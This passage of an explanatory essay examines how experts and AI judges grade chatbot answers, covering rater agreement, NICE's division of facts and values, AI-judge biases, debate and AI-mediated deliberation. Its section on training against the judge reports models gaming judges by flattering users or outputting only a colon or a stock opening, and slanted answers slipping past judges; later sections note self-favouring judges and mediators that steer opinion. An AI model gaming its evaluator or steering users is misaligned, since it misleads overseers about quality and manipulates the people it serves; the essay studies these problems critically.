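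The physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%. Clearer conversations would therefore remove some disagreement, but missing or ambiguous context explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. Some of the rest may come from inconsistency in individual doctors' judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

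*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison from China. A group of 90 mostly junior doctors and a separate group of 45 more senior doctors judged 11 AI models' answers to the same 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this produced 82,500 matched decisions. The researchers measured agreement using *macro-F1*, which scores how well the two groups' verdicts match for "met" and "not met" separately and then averages the two scores. It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, with a mean of 0.772.

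Doctors agreed in roughly 77% of cases in both projects, but these raw percentages are misleading because chance could explain more of the agreement in HealthBench. Its physicians judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. The Chinese groups in ClinConsensus judged the criterion met 51% and 54% of the time, so chance would produce about 50%. A rough calculation from these totals gives chance-corrected agreement of about 0.37 for HealthBench and 0.54 for ClinConsensus. The cases and criteria differed, so this does not show that one set of doctors was more careful.

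Many of the Chinese doctors' disagreements were about answers that were sensible but vague. In one case, a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and had nearly fainted. The doctors disagreed about whether general advice satisfied criteria that asked for specifics, such as when to seek emergency care. A better-written criterion could settle this by stating whether implied advice counts.

### Why agreement is not validity

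High agreement shows that people apply a criterion in the same way, but the criterion may still be bad. Suppose the two editors call an answer neutral whenever it gives both sides the same number of words. They will agree almost perfectly, and both will pass an evenly split answer about global warming, however one-sided the evidence is. Shared training can have a similar effect. If every doctor on a panel learned to recognise heart attacks mainly from male patients, they might all pass an answer that overlooks a heart attack in a woman.

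Researchers can also get high agreement by leaving out the hardest questions. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned Korean court judgments into lists of legal issues and asked two groups of lawyers to grade AI models' analyses of 44 cases. The lawyers' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87, well above the usual threshold of 0.67. But the researchers had excluded cases that the law leaves to a judge's discretion, such as those in which the judge chooses a prison sentence between six months and two years. Excluding them was sensible for a test with correct answers, but it leaves unknown whether the lawyers would have agreed about cases in which judges themselves might differ.

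The same caution applies to MoReBench. Two experts who applied its criteria agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.75. But they were judging whether an answer contained the reasoning a criterion described, and they could agree on that while disagreeing about what the person in the dilemma should do.

ClinConsensus gives another reason to look beyond agreement. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from top-tier hospitals to answer 285 of the cases themselves, and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. The doctors may have written less than a complete answer requires, or the criteria may include things a good doctor would reasonably leave out. More consistent grading would not show which explanation is right.

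The researchers then gave no credit to any AI model's answer that scored below 10 out of 30. This threshold is reasonable for comparing models with doctors, but every criterion counts equally, so an answer could pass while omitting the most urgent warning. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn against treating the threshold as a standard for clinical safety.

### What to do when experts disagree

Evaluators often settle disagreements by choosing one verdict and discarding the other. To test automated graders, Chiu and colleagues needed a single correct label for each of 7,176 decisions. Two experts had graded them, so the researchers picked one expert's labels at random.

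Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that developers often erase disagreement they could learn from. They call it *perspectival homogenization* when some step in development suppresses differences in perspective without good reason. Suppose nine housing officers think a question about drug use is harmless, but a tenth, who once lived in a shelter, says that applicants will lie because they fear losing their place. If the city records only the majority's verdict, it loses the tenth officer's view, which is the most informative.

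Fazelpour and Fleisher don't claim that every disagreement is valuable. Some disagreements arise because a rater misread the file, so evaluators have to ask when disagreement is likely to be informative and whose perspectives they need.

An evaluator can keep every expert's verdict and still produce the single label that practical decisions require. A caseworker has to know whether a file meets the criterion, and a company comparing two chatbots needs a score for each. The evaluator can derive the label from the verdicts by a stated rule, which can depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An objection from one of five doctors might be enough to fail an answer about drug doses, while a majority might decide a question of tone.

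Keeping the individual verdicts also helps to interpret errors. If six doctors out of ten reject an answer and the evaluator records only "not met", a model that accepts it looks as wrong as one that accepts an answer all ten reject. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend scoring models separately on the cases where doctors agree and the cases where they split. That works better with more raters than HealthBench had, because about 94% of the cases they studied had only two raters, so most of the splits were one against one.

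Asking a more senior expert to settle a disagreement makes sense only in some cases. Two doctors who disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture can ask a radiologist. If they disagree about whether a chatbot should mention a treatment the patient probably can't afford, they may be weighing honesty against kindness, and a chief physician has no better evidence than they do about which should matter more.

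### How England divides the work

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has long had to separate factual questions from value judgments. It assesses which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for, and measures their benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year at half that quality counts as half a QALY. Experts can estimate how many QALYs a drug adds, but they have no similar expertise in whether a QALY should count equally for everyone.

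In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on such questions. The council heard evidence and debated general principles, but did not assess individual drugs. NICE adopted its advice that a year of health should not count for more at one age than at another, though age could matter where it affected how well a treatment worked. Most council members also wanted some form of "rule of rescue" for identifiable people in immediate danger of death. NICE rejected this, saying that helping them at any cost would take care away from anonymous patients. The council last met in the mid-2010s, and NICE has since held public dialogues on subjects such as health inequalities under the name NICE Listens.

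Independent committees, which include clinicians, health economists and lay members, make the recommendations on individual treatments. They decide which evidence is convincing, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and whether a treatment has benefits that the QALY calculation misses. NICE's rules limit their discretion. Since 2022, for example, committees have been able to give QALYs extra weight when a condition is very severe, but only up to 1.7 times the normal weight.

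The committees also compare a treatment's cost per QALY with a threshold. For about two decades this was normally £20,000 to £30,000, a range NICE set itself. In December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices, the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. It also moved to give ministers the power to set the threshold, which leaves the committees to apply it.

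Suppose a new drug costs £12,800 more per patient than existing care and adds 0.4 QALYs, which works out at £32,000 per QALY. That figure is above the old range but within the new one, even though the evidence about the drug is the same.

There is a good case for leaving this choice to ministers because they, unlike health economists, answer to voters for the NHS budget. But a minister can raise the threshold to protect a trade agreement, and experts can help the public judge whether that was worth it. In *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost-Effectiveness Threshold*, Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) estimated that the NHS gains about one QALY for every £13,000 it spends on existing care. If that is still roughly right, spending £12,800 on the new drug would gain its patient 0.4 QALYs, while other patients would lose about one.

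## Which judgements can an AI judge make reliably?

NICE's committees assess few enough treatments to discuss each one at length. A company that wants to check a chatbot's political answers after every update has far too many for a panel of experts to read. AI judges are much cheaper than experts. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of grading one medical response at $9.17 for a clinician and about 12 cents for the most expensive AI judge tested. The saving is worthwhile only if the AI judge reaches the verdicts experts would have reached, which depends heavily on what it has to decide.

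### How expert opinion becomes an automated judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI builds judges for chatbots' answers about the news. (Hall is the Stanford political economist who studied how users perceive chatbots' slant.) The method has five steps:

1. *Expert interviews.* Senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors, assess AI-written answers and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.
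2. *Editorial standards.* A small in-house group looks for reasoning that recurs across the interviews and turns it into rules with rating scales.
3. *Expert-labelled cases.* Other experts, most of whom did not help to write the standards, apply them to a varied set of answers. If they keep disagreeing about a rule, the team rewrites it.
4. *Calibration.* The team adjusts the AI judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.
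5. *Held-out test.* The judge grades answers that played no part in calibration, and the team compares its labels with the experts'.

During calibration, the team may change the judge but not the standards. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise agreement would be to drop the standards the judge applies poorly.

The experts settled on a flowchart for judging neutrality that first sorts prompts by type. If a user asks for the case for a higher minimum wage, an answer that makes the case is neutral and a refusal is not. If a question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. An answer also fails if it treats a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one, for example by giving both views on the causes of global warming equal standing. The flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict on what Goldfarb and colleagues call "approximate neutrality". A second flowchart classifies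 failing answers as leaning left, right or neither.

### How close the judge came

Goldfarb and colleagues report the judge's performance as an *F1 score*. Suppose experts call 30 out of 100 answers slanted. A judge also flags 30, and 24 of its flags are right. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 24/30, or 0.8. Its *recall*, the share of the slanted answers that it finds, is also 24/30. F1 combines the two:

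F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8.

For the label "neutral", the same judge gets 64 out of 70 right, which gives an F1 of 0.91. The plain average of the labels' F1 scores, called the macro-F1, is 0.86, while weighting each label by how common it is gives 0.88. Weighting, which Forum AI uses for its headline figures, raises the score when a judge does worse on rare labels.

| Judgement | Experts with each other (alpha) | Judge with experts' final label (weighted F1) | Macro-F1 |
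|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The neutrality judge's F1 of 0.86 can't be compared directly with the experts' alpha of 0.72, because the two measures use different scales. About 100 of the 159 answers in the neutrality test seem to have failed. At that rate, an alpha of 0.72 means that the two experts agreed on roughly 87% of answers. The judge matched the final label on 86%, so it seems to do almost as well as the experts.

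But when the two experts disagreed, a senior expert chose between their verdicts, so one of them always matched the final label, and the average expert matched it about 93% of the time. That figure overstates the experts' accuracy, because their own votes helped to set the label. A fair figure is probably between 87% and 93%, which would put the judge slightly behind. This is still a good result for a question on which two professionals often differ. Judgements of political lean are less secure, because the experts' own agreement fell just short of the team's minimum alpha of 0.67.

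Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether a capable AI system could devise a way to grade an answer's cited sources without the experts. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, example prompts, answers and citations, and had each agent design its own grading method and revise it once. The expert-calibrated judge largely agreed with the experts about which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79. Codex's method reached 0.30, and Claude Code's reached 0.03, which is close to chance.

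The gap is large, but expertise may not have caused it. The agents had no expert labels, and each invented its own scale from 1 to 5. The experts' definition of a bad source covered commercial, informal and state-controlled outlets and those writing outside their main field. The agents never saw this definition, so they could hardly have matched it. A more informative test would give an agent the written standards without any calibration, or calibrate a judge to laypeople's labels. The comparison also covered only source quality, not neutrality. Even the calibrated judge's ranking of whole answers by sourcing quality correlated only weakly with the experts' ranking, at 0.37.

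All five authors list Forum AI as an affiliation, so the company is testing a service that it proposes. The paper argues that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and the same reasoning applies to Forum AI. The company keeps its test questions secret so that chatbot developers cannot train for them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

The final labels also don't record disagreement among the experts. When experts differ because of what Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The judge is then trained on one answer for a case that divided the panel. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this discards meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to label such cases separately. They also leave open whether a different panel of equally qualified experts would have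 labelled the cases differently.

### Which criteria judges apply well

Judging is easier for an AI when someone has already divided the standard into small questions. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to test one thing, include all the information needed to check it, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. For example, a criterion might deduct points if a response discusses an irrelevant section of the American tax code.

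Two experts and several AI judges then graded answers to 101 of the tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, who had a kappa of 0.589 with each other. Replacing one of the experts with o4-mini would therefore have made little difference to the level of agreement on these criteria. This does not show that o4-mini's grades were right, since the two experts often disagreed, and the difference between the figures is too small to suggest that it graded better than they did.

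Williams and colleagues obtained much worse results. Five AI judges and six clinicians graded responses to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, using eleven general criteria and a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on only four of the eleven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

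None of the AI judges could assess the potential for demographic bias. They gave almost all of about 3,000 responses a perfect score, while the clinicians disagreed about which ones were biased. Scores this uniform are consistent, but they don't help an evaluator identify biased responses.

Other medical studies fall between these two. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians and nine AI judges whether short exam answers were correct, given a reference answer. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared an AI judge with two eye doctors on three qualities of answers to patients' questions. The kappas in the table are best compared within each row, because the tasks differ.

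| What the graders assessed | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and financial criteria (Akyürek and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Correctness of German exam answers, best judge (Philipp and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of eye-care answers | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Empathy of eye-care answers | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Completeness of eye-care answers | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Eleven general criteria in Rwanda (Williams and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.32 |

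An AI judge's reliability seems to depend more on whether the criterion specifies what to look for than on whether it concerns facts or values, a distinction that does not explain the row for empathy. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a group of AI judges graded chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.97 with the human consensus on "No Referral" but only 0.34 on "Embellishes". Graders can check whether a reply contains a referral, but they have to interpret it to decide whether it embellishes. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in health care, concludes that they can approximate clinicians' ratings when the task concerns observable properties and the rubric is explicit. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports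 one of the strongest results, a kappa of 0.852 with physicians, for sorting answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories.

The Rwandan study differed from PRBench in several ways at once. Its criteria were general, its scale had five points instead of two, and good grading required knowledge of local conditions. The researchers also gave the judges a simple prompt and no calibration. They suggest that Rwandan clinical guidelines and worked examples might narrow the gap, so the result may understate how well a carefully prepared AI judge could grade.

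Since performance varies so much between criteria, a judge's average score can hide a complete failure on one of them. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, therefore argue that evaluators should validate a judge on each criterion separately. When they calibrated their judge of medical second opinions, they tuned its instructions for each criterion independently, so a gain on factual accuracy could not make up for a loss on safety. A housing office that validated each criterion separately might use an AI judge for "the file documents severe heart disease" and a person for "the interviewer treated the applicant with respect".

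### When judges agree with each other

AI judges can agree with each other more than with the people they are supposed to imitate. In a study by Williams and colleagues, AI judges had an average kappa of 0.53 with each other, compared with 0.32 among the clinicians, but only 0.22 with the clinicians. This is a reason for caution because evaluators often use several AI judges and are reassured when the judges agree.

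Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement between judges can at least help to repair a rubric. If five judges split over a criterion, it may be ambiguous, and someone could rewrite it. This method needs no human labels. Han and Kim divided the rubrics of three public datasets into 75 smaller criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then clarified those criteria and, where possible, added examples on which all five judges had agreed. As a control, it made the same kind of edits to an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.

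The five judges, from three companies, answered 129,770 requests. On a dataset of news summaries, clarifying the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, by 0.069. Editing the random clauses had little effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change: the estimated difference was −0.007 on a measure of how similarly two graders rank items, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, which covered medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

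The interval leaves room for a small improvement, and the human labels contain errors that limit how closely any judge can match them. Still, the result makes sense. Suppose a neutrality rubric forbids loaded terms and the judges disagree about "undocumented". An editing model could add a rule that a term is loaded if only one party uses it. The judges would then agree more often, but the people who wrote the rubric may have meant something else. Disagreement between judges can show where a rubric is unclear, but someone has to know or decide what it should say.

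Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the Rwandan study, a jury with specially chosen weights matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than the best single judge, but a jury with equal weights matched them on only one. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and specialists ranked the same medical AI tools and generally agreed about which was best. Over the full rankings, however, a jury of leading models had an average correlation of −0.067 with the specialists, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 0.467. Combining judges averages out their separate mistakes but keeps the ones they share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found one such shared tendency in a sample of 50 answers, where all four AI judges rated how chatbots handled uncertainty more leniently than the stricter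 of two clinicians did.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate typical problems, so the share in the whole field may differ. He also proposes stricter thresholds for more serious uses, including an alpha of at least 0.80 when a score decides whether a system may be released. Forum AI's neutrality labels, with an alpha of 0.72, would meet his threshold for research on chatbots but not the one for release decisions.

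### Known biases

AI judges tend to favour their own work. This bias is hard to measure because a model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. Philipp and colleagues therefore compared each model's ratings of its own answers with ratings of the same answers by models from other families. Four out of five models rated their own answers higher than the other models did. Models also tended to favour answers from their own family. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, GPT-5.5 favoured itself so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists', at −0.200. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links the bias to familiar-sounding text as well as to model family. If so, using another company's model as the judge may reduce the bias without removing it.

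This matters for the neutrality test in which Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude and its rivals. Checking a sample with GPT-5 was a reasonable precaution, although GPT-5 was also one of the chatbots being tested. Human judges can have the same problem. In the Rwandan study, clinicians favoured other clinicians' answers more strongly than any AI judge favoured those of its own family, though some of that preference may reflect better answers.

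Answer length affects some AI judges' ratings more than it affects clinicians'. Williams and colleagues found that when an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for clinicians and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Most of the judges also penalised irrelevant material too little. A judge with these biases would be a poor choice for comparing a concise political answer with a rambling one, even if the rubric didn't mention length.

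When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the result. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders, or have the judge score each answer alone.

AI judges also rarely decline to give a verdict. Philipp and colleagues allowed all their graders to abstain. Physicians did so more often as the questions became harder, but seven of the nine AI judges abstained in at most 0.51% of cases. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an AI judge to identify the cases that need a person, and should have people check a random sample of its confident verdicts.

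### Training against the judge

A judge that grades well can still fail when developers use its scores as a training target. Suppose a chatbot could give 100 kinds of answer to political questions, and 20 of them are neutral. A judge passes all 20, rejects 72 of the slanted kinds and wrongly passes the other eight, so it grades 92% of the kinds correctly. If the developers then train the chatbot until every answer passes, it will use only the 28 kinds that the judge accepts. If it uses them equally often, it will score 100%, but 29% of its answers will be slanted. The judge is as accurate as before on the original 100 kinds, but training has removed only the slanted answers that it catches.

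Developers have good reasons to use rubrics this way, because many goals have no answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model on rubric scores. Their best version scored more than a quarter higher on HealthBench than a model trained on an AI judge's overall ratings. Checking separate criteria gave a better training signal than a general impression. But HealthBench also uses an AI judge and a rubric, so the model may have partly learned to produce what such judges score highly.

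Other experiments in 2025 found that AI judges can reward answers that don't deserve it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues found that models learned to earn points by complimenting the user or praising their own answers. The researchers added a rubric to penalise these tricks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues had AI judges compare answers with a known solution, which ought to be easy. The judges often accepted a response that consisted only of a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The researchers had discovered the weakness when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings.

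Zhao and colleagues could detect the failure because the problems had correct answers. When a judge scores neutrality, a chatbot might learn to add "people of goodwill disagree" to a one-sided answer, and the judge might pass it. There would be no answer key to check the score against. Forum AI's flowchart fails answers that use talk of nuance as cover for one side, but a trained system may find other tricks that nobody has anticipated.

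As with reward models, the final test needs a different judge from the one used in training, preferably one with different biases. Experts should also grade new answers after training, because the judge's agreement with them was measured on the chatbot's earlier answers. If the judge's scores rise but the experts' do not, the chatbot has learned to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers.

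### Letting AI systems argue before a person

AI systems can also assist a human judge instead of replacing one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides who wins. The person may know much less than either system, but the researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. If one debater claims that a report supports its side, the other can point to the paragraph that contradicts it, and the person only has to check that paragraph.

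Khan and colleagues tested AI debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People judged questions about stories they had not read, while the AI debaters could quote from the text. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. This is strong evidence that debate helps with one kind of question, where the answer is in a text the judge can't see and debaters can prove a point by quoting it.

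Political disputes are a harder test because people already have opinions about them. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from a single system that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Those with mainstream beliefs improved more, but the sceptics also moved towards the correct answers. A debate could therefore help a person check whether a chatbot's claim about crime or vaccines is true.

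People may accept a single system's advice even when it is wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated explanations made physicians more likely to accept a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In a debate, the opposing debater at least has a reason to look for such errors.

The argument for debate is much weaker when the dispute is about values. Suppose one system argues that the city should house the people most likely to die outdoors, and the other argues for families with children. Each can usefully correct the other's figures and raise considerations that the person judging had missed. But both can be honest and still disagree, so there may be no lie to expose, and the person might then choose the better speaker. An evaluator could test for this by having the two systems swap sides. If the same system kept winning, the verdicts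 would reflect its skill at arguing more than the merits of either policy.

### Applying a criterion and choosing one

The evidence supports different conclusions about factual questions and about values. Philipp and colleagues could test whether a judge recognised a correct medical answer, and if physicians and the judge had both been wrong, further medical evidence could in principle have shown it. Goldfarb and colleagues could only compare their judge's neutrality verdicts with those of people using the same flowchart. Their F1 of 0.86 is evidence that the judge can apply this flowchart, but not that the flowchart is the right account of neutrality, and they don't claim it is the only or best one.

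A second company could calibrate a judge to a panel that takes neutrality to mean equal space for each side, and it might achieve the same F1. With better models, both judges would match their panels more closely, but their verdicts on global warming would not move closer together.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for separating the two tasks. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for a benchmark of Chinese legal questions and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. The AI judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, and the overall score comes from adding up the experts' weights. An AI system also helped repair faulty criteria, but the experts had to confirm every change.

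Separating a judge's findings from the weights given to each criterion shows how much a verdict can depend on the weights. Suppose a neutrality rubric gives 6 points for equal depth and 4 for reflecting the balance of evidence. One answer meets only the first criterion and another meets only the second, so the first answer wins by 6 to 4. Swapping the weights makes the second answer win, even though the judge's findings are the same. A judge that gives a single overall score has to weigh the criteria itself, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell how it did so.

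Applying a criterion always involves some choice, which limits how neatly anyone can divide the work between the people who set the criterion and the judge that applies it. If a housing criterion gives priority to people who "sleep outdoors", someone has to decide whether a man who sleeps in his car qualifies. An AI judge will produce an answer and may repeat it for every such applicant. Caseworkers would face the same gap, but they might fill it differently, and their disagreement would reveal it. An evaluator who uses an AI judge has to look for such gaps deliberately, for example by having the judge record how it interpreted the criterion in each case. The people who ratified the criterion can then accept or reject each new interpretation, and the judge can apply their decision to later cases.

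## Can AI systems mediate public deliberation or stand in for the public?

Asking people to approve each new interpretation of a rule takes time, and public consultation can be very slow. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question whether the system for allocating donor kidneys treated older patients and urgent cases fairly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates worked out a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patients praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

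AI systems could speed up such consultations in three roles, which leave people progressively less to do. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction.

| Role | What the person does | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Writes an opinion, criticises drafts and votes | Drafts statements that the group might accept |
| Representative | Gives an interview | Argues or votes in the person's place |
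| Simulation | Nothing | Produces answers that such a person might give |

### A mediator among people who take part

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with groups of about five people. Each round took about 15 minutes:

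1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements of the group's common ground.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements the group sees.
5. The group ranks those statements itself, and each person criticises the winner.
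6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.

The voting rule can be the Schulze method, which compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority. In the earlier 23-voter example, X beat Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beat Z by 13 to 10, and Z beat X by 15 to 8. The chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of 13, which is more than X's 12 against Y, so Y ranks ahead of X. Y also ranks ahead of Z, because its 13 votes against Z exceed the strength of 12 for the chain from Z through X to Y. Y therefore wins. Near-copies of a statement do not split the vote under this rule.

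The experiments involved 5,734 British adults. Most came from an online recruitment platform, and 200 formed a separate, representative sample of the population. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The human mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

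This is good evidence that the system drafts well. But the human mediators were amateurs who had no criticisms to work from, so the result does not show that the system would do better than a professional facilitator.

The groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on which side to take rose from 23% to 39%. Participants in a comparison experiment, who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, did not converge. They also did not talk to each other, so the study does not show how the machine compares with ordinary discussion. Groups also converged when they had preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that a mediator who consults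 everyone privately can help, whether human or machine.

Minorities had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their average share of their groups (29%), and this rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. The researchers estimated these weights by placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", so a statement could give a minority's position its full share and still leave out the minority's best reason for it.

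### What the mediator leaves out

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so decided in advance that democracy aims at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

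That reply is reasonable, but approval alone cannot show why people approve. Flechtner points out in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) that participants may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have found wording that nobody minded. Suppose a housing group endorses the sentence "Both families and rough sleepers deserve urgent help." Everyone can accept it without learning anything about the other side's reasons. Flechtner suggests testing such groups with the Deliberative Reason Index to see whether people's policy preferences fit their reasons better after the process than before.

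The participants also never meet. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls this a very controlled form of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it reduces people to a secondary role. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* says AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation involves. The designers accept that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, though it frees people from pressure to say what others want to hear. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours who will live beside a new shelter for years need each other's trust more than strangers helping a company write criteria for a chatbot do.

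A city that uses AI to facilitate a consultation may also find it harder to recruit participants. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the city could miss some of the objections it most needs to hear.

The mediator may also be slanted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models from several families pushed texts on contested topics in particular directions when drafting or improving them. On the social network X, an AI feature that explains users' posts favoured the pro-life side on abortion, and the researchers traced the slant to one component of its instructions. Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their representative sample and found no evidence that slanted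 statements had shifted people's views. Their result covers one system and nine questions, so a city that bought a different mediator would have to repeat the check.

A statement that a thousand people can endorse may be short and bland. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the statements in two more stages. Residents could inspect the statement at each stage. But if one person at every table held the same unusual view, it might be dropped at the first stage without anyone noticing that 100 people held it. The organisers could prevent this by comparing objections from different tables before merging the statements.

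### A representative who has interviewed you

Mediation still takes people's time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews a person about a policy question and then joins a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI system drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

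The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations in which AI agents, acting on behalf of invented people, discussed how to govern large groups of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. They accepted general wording too easily, so the researchers instead had agents divide a budget among four priorities, which forces a choice. For privacy, for example, the priorities included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

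They measured each person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched what that person wanted. Suppose someone wants to give four priorities 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the budget, and the group gives each 25%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points. Half their sum is 20, so the match is 100 − 20, or 80 points.

In 5,947 simulated deliberations, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Instructions to argue more analytically made no detectable difference. Even small effects can be detected in a sample this large, but these effects are still a problem for political equality, because two residents with the same opinions could have unequal influence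 if they set up their agents differently.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 746 Americans, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant tried three processes in random order:

- In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion instead.
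- With a *single AI*, one system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using four invented interviews as well.

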